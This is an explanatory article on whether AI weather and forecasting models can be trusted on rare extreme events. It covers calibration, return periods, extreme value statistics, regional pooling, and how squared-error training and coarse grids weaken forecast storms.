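# Can AI forecasting systems be trusted on rare, high-impact events?

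## What it means to trust a forecast of a rare event

AI forecasting systems are programs that find patterns in past data and use them to predict what comes next. Some forecast the weather, while others estimate how often a river will flood or how likely an election result or a war is. They learn from examples, but there are very few examples of the most harmful events. Four decades of records may include one catastrophic storm for a given city, or none. This problem is older than AI. Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Tohoku earthquake in 2011 both exceeded what conventional risk estimates had allowed for. Public warnings now draw on AI systems, so it matters whether scarce data leads those systems to overestimate or underestimate extreme events.

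### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 200 different days, rain should fall on about 20 of them. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes. A single forecast therefore can't show whether the forecaster is calibrated, even once we know whether it rained.

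Forecasts can be calibrated without being very useful. Suppose a riverside town floods on 10 days out of 1,000. Anna knows this average and forecasts a 1% chance of flooding every morning, so she is perfectly calibrated. Ben watches the gauges upstream. He forecasts 40% on 20 of the days, 8 of which bring a flood, and 0.2% on the other 980, 2 of which bring a flood. Ben is calibrated too, but his forecasts are far more useful because they separate the high-risk days from the rest.

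How much more useful Ben's forecasts are depends on what the town can do with them. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the AI weather model of the same name, uses a standard rule: prepare whenever the probability of the event exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparation avoids. In its heatwave example the ratio is one to twenty, so the rule is to prepare at any probability above 5%. Suppose sandbags cost the town $5,000 a day and prevent all the damage from a flood, which would otherwise cost $100,000. Anna's forecast of 1% is always below the 5% threshold, so the town never prepares and loses $1,000,000 over the 1,000 days. With Ben's forecasts, it prepares 20 times for $100,000 and is unprepared for two floods, for a total of $300,000.

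Anna's forecasts lack what statisticians call sharpness, meaning how concentrated a forecast is. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes. The usual aim is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated, a principle that *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) traces to the statistician Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) supports this principle with a proof that, among forecasts that are calibrated in a suitably strict sense, one is sharper than another exactly when its average error is lower.

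Carla, a third forecaster, picks out the same 20 dangerous days as Ben but gives them only a 4% chance of flooding, and the rest 0.94%. Her probabilities add up to ten floods over the whole period, which is how many occurred, so she looks right on average. She also ranks the days exactly as Ben does. But her forecasts for the dangerous days are too low by a factor of ten. Because 4% is just under the town's threshold, the town loses the same $1,000,000 as it did with Anna. Average agreement can hide this kind of failure, especially for rare events, because ordinary days dominate the average.

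### Return periods and short records

Engineers and insurers usually express rarity as a return period, the average time between events at or above a given level. The US Geological Survey's guide *Floods* explains that a "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, and a town that had one last year still faces a 1% chance this year.

A short record can reveal little about how likely a rare event is. If an event has a constant 1% chance each year and the years are independent, the probability of seeing none in 43 years is 0.99⁴³, or about 65%. For example, *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) used the 43 years from 1979 to 2021 to define local weather records for its tests of AI forecasts.

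| Return period | Chance in any one year | Chance of no such event in 43 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 1% |
| 50 years | 2% | 42% |
| 100 years | 1% | 65% |
| 500 years | 0.2% | 92% |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 96% |

An event's absence from the record is therefore weak evidence that it is nearly impossible, and its presence can make it look more likely than it is. A 100-year event, which has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, has about a 28% chance of occurring exactly once in 43 years and a 7% chance of occurring more than once. Estimating its yearly probability by counting would give zero if it never occurred, 2.3% if it occurred once, and at least 4.7% if it occurred more than once. So a short record for any one place can make the estimate too high or too low, though for events this rare it is more often too low.

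Statisticians can estimate rare levels better by fitting a curve to the whole record than by counting past events. USGS sets a minimum of ten years of data for this analysis, prefers many more, and warns that the estimated level of the 100-year flood will change as data accumulates, especially after a huge flood. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review of 73 studies, note that weather records are now broken much more often than they would be in a stable climate, so a level that had a 100-year return period in 1980 may have a much shorter one today.

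Data from many places contain far more information about rare events than data from one. Across 1,000 sites with unrelated weather, about ten should see a 100-year event in any given year, so 43 years of data should contain about 430 of them, even though most sites would have none. The real gain is smaller because sites share weather, and a single heatwave can cover half a continent. It is still large enough that an event that is rare at any one place may not be rare in the training data.

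### Three degrees of rarity

Some extreme events are rare but present in the training data. Messori and colleagues point out, for example, that several decades of data may hold many cases comparable to a heatwave in the hottest 1% of days for its location. The concern is that training may have given such events little weight because they make up a small share of the data.

Other events are unprecedented in one place but have happened elsewhere. Dubai's rainfall in 2024 was roughly twice the largest amount in the training data for the region, but similar storms had struck other parts of the world. A global weather model could in principle have learned from those storms, unlike a model trained only on Gulf data.

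Some even rarer events have no precedent anywhere in the data, and climate scientists call them gray swans. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for events that are physically possible but rarer and stronger than anything in a model's training set. Hakim and Agrawal (2026) constructed some in *Gray Swan Factory*. They made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until a weather model produced a storm that turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, which means it was a stronger storm. Nobody has observed such a storm, but it is possible under the physics of that simulation.

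These definitions can be hard to apply. Whether an event appears "anywhere in the data" depends on the dataset. The North Sea flood of 1953 is well known to Dutch engineers but lies outside any training set that begins in 1979. Similar events must also share a mechanism. Sun and colleagues note that winter storms at middle latitudes reach the same low pressures as the strongest tropical cyclones but draw their energy from a different process. Van Velthoven and colleagues observe that a new local record may resemble conditions elsewhere in a model's training data, while an atmospheric state unlike any in training may break no record. Even a shared threshold can mean different things for different systems. Two of the models they tested had training data that ended in 2018 and 2021, so a record set in 2020 came after the first model's training period but within the second's.

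### The forecasters and how they learn

Most current AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather (a "reanalysis") by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) describes how a reanalysis blends old observations with a physical model of the atmosphere that fills the gaps between them. ERA5 provides hourly values on a 31-kilometre grid from 1940 to the present, but developers commonly train on data from 1979 onward.

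ERA5 is an estimate, and it can understate extremes before any AI model is trained on it. In *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, Hersbach, Bell and colleagues describe Storm Egon, which crossed the English Channel in January 2017. Instruments measured a top gust of 40.6 metres per second, compared with 32.7 in ERA5 and 38.7 in early output from its finer-grained successor, ERA6. A model that reproduced ERA5 without error would have put Egon's worst gust about a fifth too low. ECMWF expects to publish the first ERA6 data towards the end of 2027.

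A deterministic weather model, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast or Huawei's Pangu-Weather, gives one forecast. It is trained to take the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predict the state a few hours later, matching ERA5 closely. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as the next input. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes training ECMWF's model first on single 6-hour steps, then on chains of steps up to 72 hours. Developers often measure how close a prediction is by squared error, which rewards a model for predicting the average of the outcomes that are still possible.

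An ensemble gives many forecasts, and the share of them in which an event occurs is used as its probability. If 3 of 50 members put the temperature above 40 °C, the forecast probability is 6%. Physics-based ensembles, which solve equations of atmospheric motion, vary mainly because each run starts from slightly different conditions. AI ensembles can also build randomness into the model. At each step, GenCast starts from random noise and refines it in several passes into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours later, given the two preceding states. Thirty steps produce a 15-day forecast, and repeating the process with new noise produces another. Price and colleagues trained GenCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 and found its calibration as good as or better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. But their measures average over many forecasts, so they can miss the same kind of problem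 that Carla's forecasts have.

Other developers train the ensemble directly on a score for whole probability distributions. Some add data beyond ERA5. ECMWF trained its AI ensemble on ERA5 up to 2017 and on eight years of the analyses that start its daily forecasts. It has run the ensemble alongside its physics-based system since July 2025. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes a model that also takes in raw observations.

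Ensembles have a counting problem similar to that of the 43-year record. An event with a true probability of 0.1% will be missing from all 50 members of a perfect ensemble about 95% of the time, and the forecast will then be 0%. The average over thousands of forecasts can still be right, but no one can tell from a single forecast whether an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance or is impossible.

Learned flood models take rainfall, temperature and the features of a river basin as input, and their developers fit them to gauge measurements of river flow. Hazard models instead generate many artificial events so that planners can estimate how often rain or wind will exceed a given level over the long run. StormGen, the subject of *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), generates a storm's development from its initial rainfall. Its users want the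 mix of storms to be right across centuries, which can't be checked against a single day's weather.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next word across a very large body of text, with further training on human feedback and on tasks. Given a question such as whether a government will fall by June, a language model writes a probability, sometimes after searching the news. World events have no uniform record like the ERA5 weather dataset in which anyone could look up how often something happened, so degrees of rarity are harder to distinguish. A coup in a country that has never had one has many counterparts elsewhere in the training text, but the first use of a new kind of weapon may have none, or may have them only in novels.

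### Three ways to be wrong

Suppose a hurricane has a 30% chance of bringing winds above 60 metres per second to a port, and that those winds would reach about 75. One system gives the right probability but never predicts winds above 65, so a harbour wall built to its forecasts would fail. Another system gives a probability of 10% and the correct wind speeds if the storm strikes, while a rival gives 3%. The 10% system is a better choice than the 3% one, though its probability is still only a third of the true one.

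Probability, size and ranking against an alternative are also separate in practice. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one and found that a system could score better than its rival, predict the right overall frequency of records, or be accurate on the records that did occur, without doing the others. Some of the dispute over whether AI can forecast record-breaking weather arises because studies measured different properties.

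Trusting a forecaster on rare events means believing three things about it. The first is that when it gives an extreme event a probability of 5%, the event happens about one time in twenty. The second is that when the event happens, its size falls within the range the forecast made likely. The third is that the forecaster predicts extremes, as well as ordinary days, better than the source that would be used instead, such as a physics-based model or the historical frequency. Each belief needs its own evidence at each degree of rarity, because success with heatwaves that have many precedents is little evidence of success with storms that have none. For a gray swan, the probability can't be checked, because until the event happens there is no observed frequency to compare with the forecast.

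## What extreme value statistics can say about events nobody has seen

Statisticians can estimate the probability of an unprecedented storm by fitting a curve to the largest values on record and extending it beyond them. Extreme value theory narrows the choice to one small family of curves, whether the values are rainfall, wind or insurance claims. It doesn't determine which curve in the family applies, and 43 years of data is often not enough to tell.

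### Two limit theorems

The average of many independent values tends to follow a bell curve, for almost any distribution the values came from. The largest of many values obeys a similar rule. Take the wettest day of each year at one gauge, which statisticians call a block maximum because it is the largest value in a block of days. Suppose the days are independent and share one distribution. By the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, if the suitably rescaled maxima settle down to any limit as the blocks grow longer, that limit is a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution:

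P(maximum ≤ x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

The location μ sets where typical maxima lie, and the scale σ sets how much they vary from year to year. The shape ξ controls how quickly values become rarer as they get larger.

Annual maxima waste data, because the second-wettest day of one year may beat the wettest day of another. The Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem uses every value above a high threshold u. Under the same conditions, as the threshold rises, the amounts by which values exceed it tend to a generalised Pareto distribution:

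P(X − u > y, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The shape ξ is the same in both formulas, but this σ is a different scale that depends on the threshold. Patel and Schneider (2025), in *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*, fitted both curves to nearly 13,000 years of daily rain from a simulated planet covered in water. For return periods beyond about six years, the two curves gave almost identical levels.

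Extrapolation is possible because, if excesses over u follow the Pareto curve, excesses over any higher threshold v follow it too, with the same shape and with scale σ + ξ(v − u). We can therefore use days just above the threshold to learn about days far above it. Most familiar distributions satisfy the conditions, as Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) point out in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, a review of how this theory can help machine learning.

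### The shape parameter and its upper limit

Suppose daily rainfall excesses over 20 mm at a gauge have a scale of 5 mm. If the shape is 0, the tail is exponential, and every extra 5 mm cuts the probability of exceeding that amount by a factor of about 2.7. The average excess over any threshold of 20 mm or more is 5 mm.

If the shape parameter is positive, the tail is heavy and has no upper limit, and the average excess over a threshold grows as the threshold rises. With a shape of 0.1, for example, days with more than 20 mm of rain exceed 20 mm by 5.6 mm on average, and days with more than 40 mm exceed 40 mm by 7.8 mm.

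If the shape is negative, the excesses shrink as the threshold rises, and the curve stops at u − σ/ξ. With a shape of −0.1, this limit is 70 mm, and the formula gives any higher value a probability of zero. In a 500-year run of a more realistic climate model, Patel and Schneider found negative shapes for temperature in every region. For rain, the shape was slightly positive over much of the planet.

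A hard limit on heat is physically plausible, but the estimated limit can be badly wrong. In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and western Canada broke all-time records by large margins and killed hundreds of people. *Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023) describes how temperatures across much of the region exceeded the upper limits that statisticians had fitted to single stations, even after an adjustment for climate change, which meant the fitted curves had given the event zero probability. Weather services forecast it well several days ahead because they started from the state of the atmosphere that week rather than from each station's past maxima.

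Krakauer (2024), in *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution*, considers the hard limit unrealistic in many applications and replaces it with an unbounded tail. The modified curve forecast heat and sea-level extremes from past data better than the ordinary one. The same difficulty arises with the largest earthquake a fault can produce.

### A 100-year level from 43 years of data

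The Pareto curve leads directly to return levels. Suppose values exceed u on average λ times a year. The expected number of exceedances of a higher level z is then λ[1 + ξ(z − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ) a year. The T-year level is the z at which this number equals 1/T, and solving for it gives

z = u + (σ/ξ) × [(λT)^ξ − 1]

Take the gauge above, with a threshold of 20 mm, a scale of 5 mm and two exceedances a year. For the 100-year level, λT is 200. If the shape is 0.1, then 200^0.1 is about 1.70, and the level is 20 + 50 × 0.70, or about 55 mm. Other shapes and return periods give these levels, in millimetres:

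| Return period | Shape −0.1 | Shape 0.1 | Shape 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 33 | 37 | 44 |
| 100 years | 41 | 55 | 85 |
| 1,000 years | 47 | 77 | 166 |

The values in the columns are fairly close at ten years, a period the record covers several times over. At 100 years the highest value is twice the lowest, and at 1,000 years it is three and a half times the lowest. Probabilities differ even more. A day with 55 mm of rain has a return period of about 22 years if the shape parameter is 0.3, 100 years if it is 0.1, and 85,000 years if it is −0.1.

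A record of 43 years would hold about 86 exceedances. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives a variance that implies a large-sample standard error of (1 + ξ)/√n for the estimated shape ξ, where n is the number of exceedances. With a shape of 0.1 and 86 exceedances, the standard error is about 0.12. An estimate of 0.1 would have a 95% interval from about −0.13 to 0.33, which includes the shapes in all three columns of the table. Halving the error would take 172 years of data.

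The table holds the scale at 5 mm for simplicity. A real fit also estimates the scale, and the two errors partly cancel, because samples that make the shape look too high tend to make the scale look too low. By the standard large-sample formulas, the 100-year level in the middle column has a standard error of about 9 mm when the fit estimates both parameters, compared with about 12 mm from the error in the shape alone. Belzile and Davison saw a similar effect in summer rainfall from Padua between 1878 and 2016, where the estimated shape varied a good deal with the threshold while the 100-year level stayed roughly constant. So the table overstates the uncertainty somewhat, but a standard error of 9 mm on a level of 55 mm is still large for sizing a drain.

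Short records can also bias the estimate. Patel and Schneider cut their 13,000 simulated years into pieces of 10, 30 and 100 years and fitted a GEV curve to each. At 40 degrees latitude, the typical 10-year piece gave return levels that were too low for every return period beyond about ten years. Where the true shape parameter was negative, short records made the estimate too negative because few of them contained a value near the upper limit, so the return levels were too low. Where it was positive, the error was smaller and tended to go the other way.

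In the more realistic simulation, estimates of the 100-year temperature from short records were up to 1.5 °C too low in places, while 10-year records led to large overestimates of extreme rain in parts of the tropics. These systematic errors mostly disappeared with 30 to 50 years of data, though more slowly for temperature than for rain. An estimate from a single record of that length could still be 20% above or below the true return level. Short records therefore lead most clearly to underestimates for heat, while the direction of the error for rain varies by place.

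### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation treats the 86 exceedances as independent, but a storm that lasts three days can produce three of them. Under mild conditions the Pareto limit still holds for such data, but they contain less information than 86 independent exceedances would. If the 86 wet days came from only 40 separate storms, the standard error of the shape parameter would be about 0.17. The traditional remedy is to keep only the peak of each storm, but this requires a rule for where one storm ends and the next begins, which adds uncertainty.

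The calculation also assumes a stable climate. *The Effect of a Short Observational Record* (Zeder et al., 2023) tested the usual method on large sets of climate simulations and on artificial data. Fits to short records generally underestimated extreme temperatures and made rare heatwaves look rarer than they were. The error has grown in recent decades as warming has become apparent. Statisticians can let the curve shift with global temperature, but they must then estimate the size of the shift from the same short record. Bias also arises when a disaster prompts the analysis, because the result depends on whether the analyst includes that disaster in the data.

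Both theorems describe a limit that real data don't reach. A low threshold includes ordinary days that don't follow the Pareto curve, while a high one leaves too few values to fit. Data can also approach the limit slowly. For bell-curve data, the shape is zero in the limit, but in practice a fit gives a negative value. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 ways of choosing the threshold and found none entirely satisfactory. In most cases ordinary values shade gradually into extreme ones, so there is no correct threshold.

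Block size matters mainly when estimating levels outside the range of the data. *Detected changes in precipitation extremes at their native scales* (2019) describes a simulation in which the bias for 1,000-year levels was about ten times larger with blocks of 5 values than with blocks of 200. Block size made very little difference for levels within the range of the data.

Extrapolation also requires moderate and extreme events to share a mechanism. Zhang and colleagues note that when earlier analysts added the summer of 2021 to the Pacific Northwest records, the curve fitted many stations markedly worse, as though that summer had come from a different distribution. The heat arose in an unusual way. Days before, a band of very moist air over the Pacific had released heat into the atmosphere, and the air then warmed further as it sank over land. Seventy ordinary summers may have held little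 information about that combination.

### Borrowing data from other places

Waiting 172 years is impractical, so the main way to gain information is to pool records from several places. *Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications* (2016) describes this as "trading space for time". If 16 gauges had independent weather and the same shape parameter, pooling them would cut its standard error from 0.12 to 0.03. With the scale still fixed at 5 mm, the 95% range for the 100-year level would narrow from 39–92 mm to about 50–61 mm.

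Different gauges can record the same storms, which can greatly increase the error of an estimate pooled across them. The gain from each added site also shrinks, so the hydrologists Hosking and Wallis advised against regions of more than 20 sites, according to *Usefulness of the Reversible Jump Markov Chain Monte Carlo Model* (2008).

Pooling also replaces random error with possible bias, since the places may not share the same tail shape. Regional methods commonly assume that they do, which *A Bayesian spatial hierarchical model for extreme precipitation in Great Britain* (2017) calls "arguably simplistic". In the British data, that assumption let a few events determine the estimated heaviness of the tail across the whole south-east.

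Zanger, Bücher and colleagues (2023) show in *Regional Pooling in Extreme Event Attribution Studies* how much the choice of places to pool can matter. They reanalysed the rain that caused the floods of July 2021 in western Europe, using rainfall on the wettest day of each April-to-September season from 1950 to 2021 in 16 grid cells between the northern Alps and the Netherlands. Pooling all 16 cells gave a 100-year level of 58.4 mm for the climate of 2021. Leaving out one cell that experts had already judged to be different lowered it to 52.7 mm. The pooled data showed a clear increase with global temperature, but the most affected cell on its own showed no trend.

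Zanger and colleagues propose statistical tests for deciding which places to pool. In their simulations, pooling the places that passed gave better estimates of the 100-year level than using one place alone in almost every scenario. But a place may pass only because there are too few data to reveal a difference, so they advise letting expert knowledge overrule a pass. *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* (2021) also tests clusters of Florida rain gauges for equal tails, then weights each gauge to reduce the error.

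Combining many short records helps most when analysts fit one curve to all the data. Patel and Schneider found that the median of many separate 10-year fits stayed too low however many they used, because every fit shared the same bias. A pooled return period still refers to one place. Using 15 of the European cells, Zanger and colleagues estimated that rain at the local 100-year level should fall somewhere in the region about once every 19 years. A government planning for the whole region needs the regional frequency, while an engineer designing one bridge needs the local one.

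For the Pacific Northwest, Zhang and colleagues built a model of temperatures at 438 stations from 1950 to 2020 that accounted for greenhouse gases, drought, ocean conditions and heatwaves striking many stations at once. Its central estimates of the upper limits were above the observed 2021 temperatures at more than 96% of stations. This is good evidence that curves fitted to single stations had left out useful information, but weaker evidence that the model would have given a useful warning. An upper limit above the observed temperature means only that the event was possible, and the researchers built the model after the heatwave, when they already knew the temperatures it had to allow for.

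Whether AI weather models can pool experience between regions in a similar way is a question for experiments on their training data.

### What the theory offers machine learning

A flexible model such as a neural network makes almost no assumptions about how its data arose. That helps where examples are dense, but beyond them its output can be arbitrary. Engelke and colleagues stress that any statistical guarantee in a region without data requires an added assumption. Extreme value theory provides some fairly mild assumptions, and the resulting guarantees depend on whether the inputs or the outcomes are extreme.

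Suppose an engineer wants to use rainfall and soil moisture to estimate the river flow that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being exceeded under given conditions. An ordinary learner can't estimate this level well, because almost none of its examples exceed it. In extreme quantile regression, a standard learner first estimates a more moderate level, such as the flow with a 1-in-10 chance of being exceeded under each set of conditions. A second learner, often a random forest or neural network, then estimates how the scale and shape of the excesses above that level vary with the conditions. The Pareto formula uses these estimates to extrapolate to unfamiliar flows, so the learners only have to interpolate between familiar conditions. The method assumes that the Pareto limit holds for every set of conditions, and it doesn't help when the rainfall itself is unlike anything in the data.

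Extreme inputs need different assumptions. Suppose a model has to predict from the rain at several gauges whether a dam will overflow. The theory assumes that the mix of rainfall patterns stays about the same as very large storms get larger, and that some of the largest storms cause an overflow while others don't. Under these assumptions, the best rule that uses only the proportions of rain between gauges, and not the total, has an error rate that gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable as storms grow. A developer can therefore train on the largest storms in the record and apply the result to larger ones. There are also error bounds for finite samples, but they depend on the number of extreme examples rather than the size of the whole dataset, so more data from ordinary days adds little.

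Engelke and colleagues describe a method for numerical predictions that first puts the input and the outcome on a common standard scale. On that scale, the median outcome for large inputs is in many cases close to a straight line, which is easy to extend. The relative error stays under control only up to a distance beyond the data that depends on the sample size.

Generative models, which turn random noise into artificial samples, can fail on extremes in a way that more training does not fix. A generative adversarial network, one common type, can produce only bounded values from bounded noise and only light tails from bell-curve noise, even if the real data have heavy tails. Developers can use heavy-tailed noise or fit a Pareto tail to each variable separately, but neither guarantees that extremes will occur together in the right combinations, such as a storm surge with a river flood. No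 simple family of curves covers joint extremes as the Pareto family covers single ones, and a weather forecast has a very large number of variables.

Prediction intervals have a similar limitation. Conformal prediction, a popular method for building them, sets an interval's width from the model's errors on held-out cases and guarantees how often the interval will contain the truth. With 999 held-out cases, it can't give a useful guarantee for an interval meant to miss the truth less than once in 1,000 predictions. Fitting a Pareto tail to the errors makes such intervals possible, but the guarantee then holds only in the limit of large samples and under further assumptions.

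Engelke and colleagues' framework also requires training and future cases to come from the same distribution, even though the future cases of interest lie far out in its tail. Climate change breaks that condition. A neural network with a Pareto tail fitted to weather from 1979 to 2018 would still need an adjustment for warming, as the station curves in the Pacific Northwest did.

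## Why a model trained on past data can misjudge extremes

An AI model may misjudge extremes because it has seen few examples of them, but also because of its training goal, its grid and the form of its output. Some of these errors would remain even with 10,000 years of training data. Some lead to overestimates and others to underestimates, and they need different remedies.

### Rare cases carry little weight

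Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over all examples. A global map at a resolution of a quarter of a degree has about a million cells, so a storm whose damaging winds cover 100 of them takes up 0.01% of the map, and most maps contain no such storm. Squaring the errors partly makes up for this, because an error of 20 metres per second counts 400 times as much as an error of 1. But if a model were wrong by 20 in the storm and by 1 everywhere else, the storm would contribute only about 4% of that map's total error.

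Rare storms carry little weight in the average error a model is trained to minimise. When data or training is limited, the network tends to treat a rare storm like the ordinary storms it resembles, which usually makes the forecast too weak. Low weight alone wouldn't cause this. The forecast that minimises the average error is the best one for each situation, however rare, so a large enough network with enough data and training would get the rare storms right too. *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* (Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues, 2026) lists the imbalance between rare and ordinary storms as one cause of weak cyclone forecasts, along with coarse resolution and squared-error training.

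### Squared error and the double penalty

Suppose a storm has a 30% chance of hitting a port, where the wind will reach 60 metres per second if it hits and 20 if it misses. Training on squared error favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes (the conditional mean). Here that is 32, which will not occur in either case. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that some developers train on absolute error instead, which favours the median. The median here is 20, so the forecast gives no sign that the storm might hit.

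Averaging also flattens storms whose position is uncertain. Suppose a storm will add 30 metres per second to the wind in one of two neighbouring cells, with equal chances. A forecast that puts the storm in one cell has no error half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 30 in both cells, because it misses the storm in one and predicts a storm that isn't there in the other. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The squared errors then add up to 1,800, so the average is 900. Forecasting no storm also gives a total squared error of 900, while forecasting an extra 15 in both cells gives 450 every time, so training favours a storm half as strong and twice as wide.

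*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that an imperfect forecast minimises its squared error by varying less than the weather. If the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with the outcome, the expected squared error is σ² + 1 − 2σρ, which is lowest when σ = ρ. A forecast with a correlation of 0.9 therefore has the lowest error when it varies 0.9 times as much as the weather. Small features become unpredictable soonest, so they lose variance first. In GraphCast's 5-day forecasts, features about 1,250 kilometres across had lost a quarter of their variance.

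Subich and colleagues then changed only the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, so that it scored the strength of features at each scale separately from their position. They briefly retrained GraphCast with this loss, using the same 2016–2021 data as the last stage of its original training. This reduced the smallest scale at which its forecasts were realistic from 1,250 to 160 kilometres. For tropical cyclones in the summer of 2022, the original model's forecasts became weaker with lead time, while the retrained model's storms stayed about as strong as in the weather analyses it learned from. Both models placed the storms equally well. The retrained model had no additional storms to learn from, which is strong evidence that the original's extra weakness came from the loss. However, the retrained model's long forecasts contained too much small-scale variation.

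The length of the forecasts used in training also affects how well a model predicts storm strength. Philippé and colleagues compared versions of ECMWF's model, all trained with squared error, on cyclones from 2022 to 2024. Fine-tuning on chains of forecasts up to 72 hours long gave accurate tracks but made storms much too weak. Fine-tuning on single 6-hour steps kept most of the gain in track accuracy and predicted central pressure better than ECMWF's physics-based model beyond 36 hours. Four days before 13 May 2023, the single-step version predicted a central pressure of 946 hectopascals for Cyclone Mocha, while the version trained on chains predicted 971. The observed value was 944. This is probably because a storm's position is nearly certain 6 hours ahead, so the average of the possible outcomes is still a sharp storm, whereas 72 hours ahead the average covers many positions. The single-step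 version predicted stronger storms but was less accurate on general measures.

Smoothing makes high values too low and low values too high, so a deterministic model forecasts too few extremes of both kinds. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this results from the training target, not a defect in the model. There is good evidence that a lack of information isn't the cause. Biegert and colleagues compared three AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model on record-breaking weather in 2022. The AI models forecast too few records, but the differences in score came mainly from miscalibration rather than a poorer ability to separate dangerous cases from ordinary ones. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used the same method to convert each model's single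 forecasts into probabilities. GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. The conversion used the same data as the test, so the results measure the information in the forecasts, and a weather service might not do as well.

### Conditions with no data

Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, show how a flexible network can make errors where it has no training data. They trained a network on 100 points from a surface with a narrow peak, leaving out every point near the peak. The network fitted the rest of the surface well but missed the peak entirely.

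They also prove a general result about what they call data-consistent estimators, meaning models that do better where they have data. Let y(x) be the true outcome under conditions x, ŷ(x) the model's prediction, and E a set of extreme conditions with probability δ or less. Suppose no training example falls in E. The model is data-consistent if

|net error outside E| ≤ C × |net error inside E|, with C < 1

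where the net error is the integral of y − ŷ, weighted by how likely the conditions are. The errors in the extremes must therefore be large enough to outweigh those in ordinary conditions, even though extremes are rare. The theorem says that if the number of independent training examples n is at most log p / log(1 − δ), then with probability at least p

W₁ ≥ (1 − C) × |net error inside E|

W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount by which outcomes in the model's distribution would have to move to match the true distribution.

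The condition on n makes it likely that the training data contain no extremes. With a 1% chance a year and 43 yearly examples, p is 65%, the same as the chance that a 43-year record contains no 100-year event. The bound holds because W₁ is at least the difference between the two averages, and errors outside E can cancel only a fraction C of the error inside it. Suppose a model puts a river 4 metres too low in the most extreme 1% of conditions. Those conditions contribute 0.04 metres to its average error, so if C is 0.25, W₁ is at least 0.03 metres. This minimum is small despite the 4-metre error during floods because floods make up only 1% of conditions.

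The theorem assumes that the model does worse in the extremes, so it doesn't show that neural networks must fail there, and a model that extrapolated correctly would not meet the definition. Chang and Sapsis calculate C only for a simple example and expect it to depend on the network, the data and the smoothness of the true system. Because the bound uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether the model predicts too much or too little. The theorem also treats the outcome as fully determined by the conditions, so the error it describes comes only from sparse data and not from averaging over possible futures.

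Their remedy adds a training penalty that pulls the model's outcomes towards a distribution supplied in advance, such as an extreme value curve. This produces extremes of about the right size and frequency but doesn't determine where or when they occur. In the peak experiment, 20 networks trained this way put the peak in widely different places. Chang and Sapsis also applied the method to rainfall maps. After training on half a year of detailed maps, their model matched the tail of 25 years of data, but it showed heavy rain on a day that had none. If the supplied tail is too heavy, the model's extremes will be too large.

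### Grids and ensemble sizes

Each cell on a 31-kilometre grid holds one wind speed. If a hurricane's strongest winds, 70 metres per second, fill half a cell and the other half has winds of 40, the cell's average is 55. Even a model that reproduced this data perfectly would miss the peak by 15 metres per second. A perfect copy of ERA5 would likewise miss Storm Egon's peak gusts. More years of data on the same grid wouldn't help. The winds are consistently too weak and the central pressures too high, and testing a model against the same coarse data can't reveal the error.

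Coarse training data may also make the forecasts in an ensemble spread apart too slowly. In the real atmosphere, tiny differences grow quickly through small-scale motions, which is known as the butterfly effect. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks on data from a simplified chaotic system, varying how complete the data were but keeping the loss the same. Tiny errors grew rapidly only when the data included enough of the small, fast scales, so they argue that coarse data, rather than conditional-mean training, is the main reason AI weather models lack this rapid growth. An ensemble that started from tiny differences would then be too narrow and give extremes too little probability. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because AI and physics-based ensembles spread at similar rates when the starting differences are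 larger.

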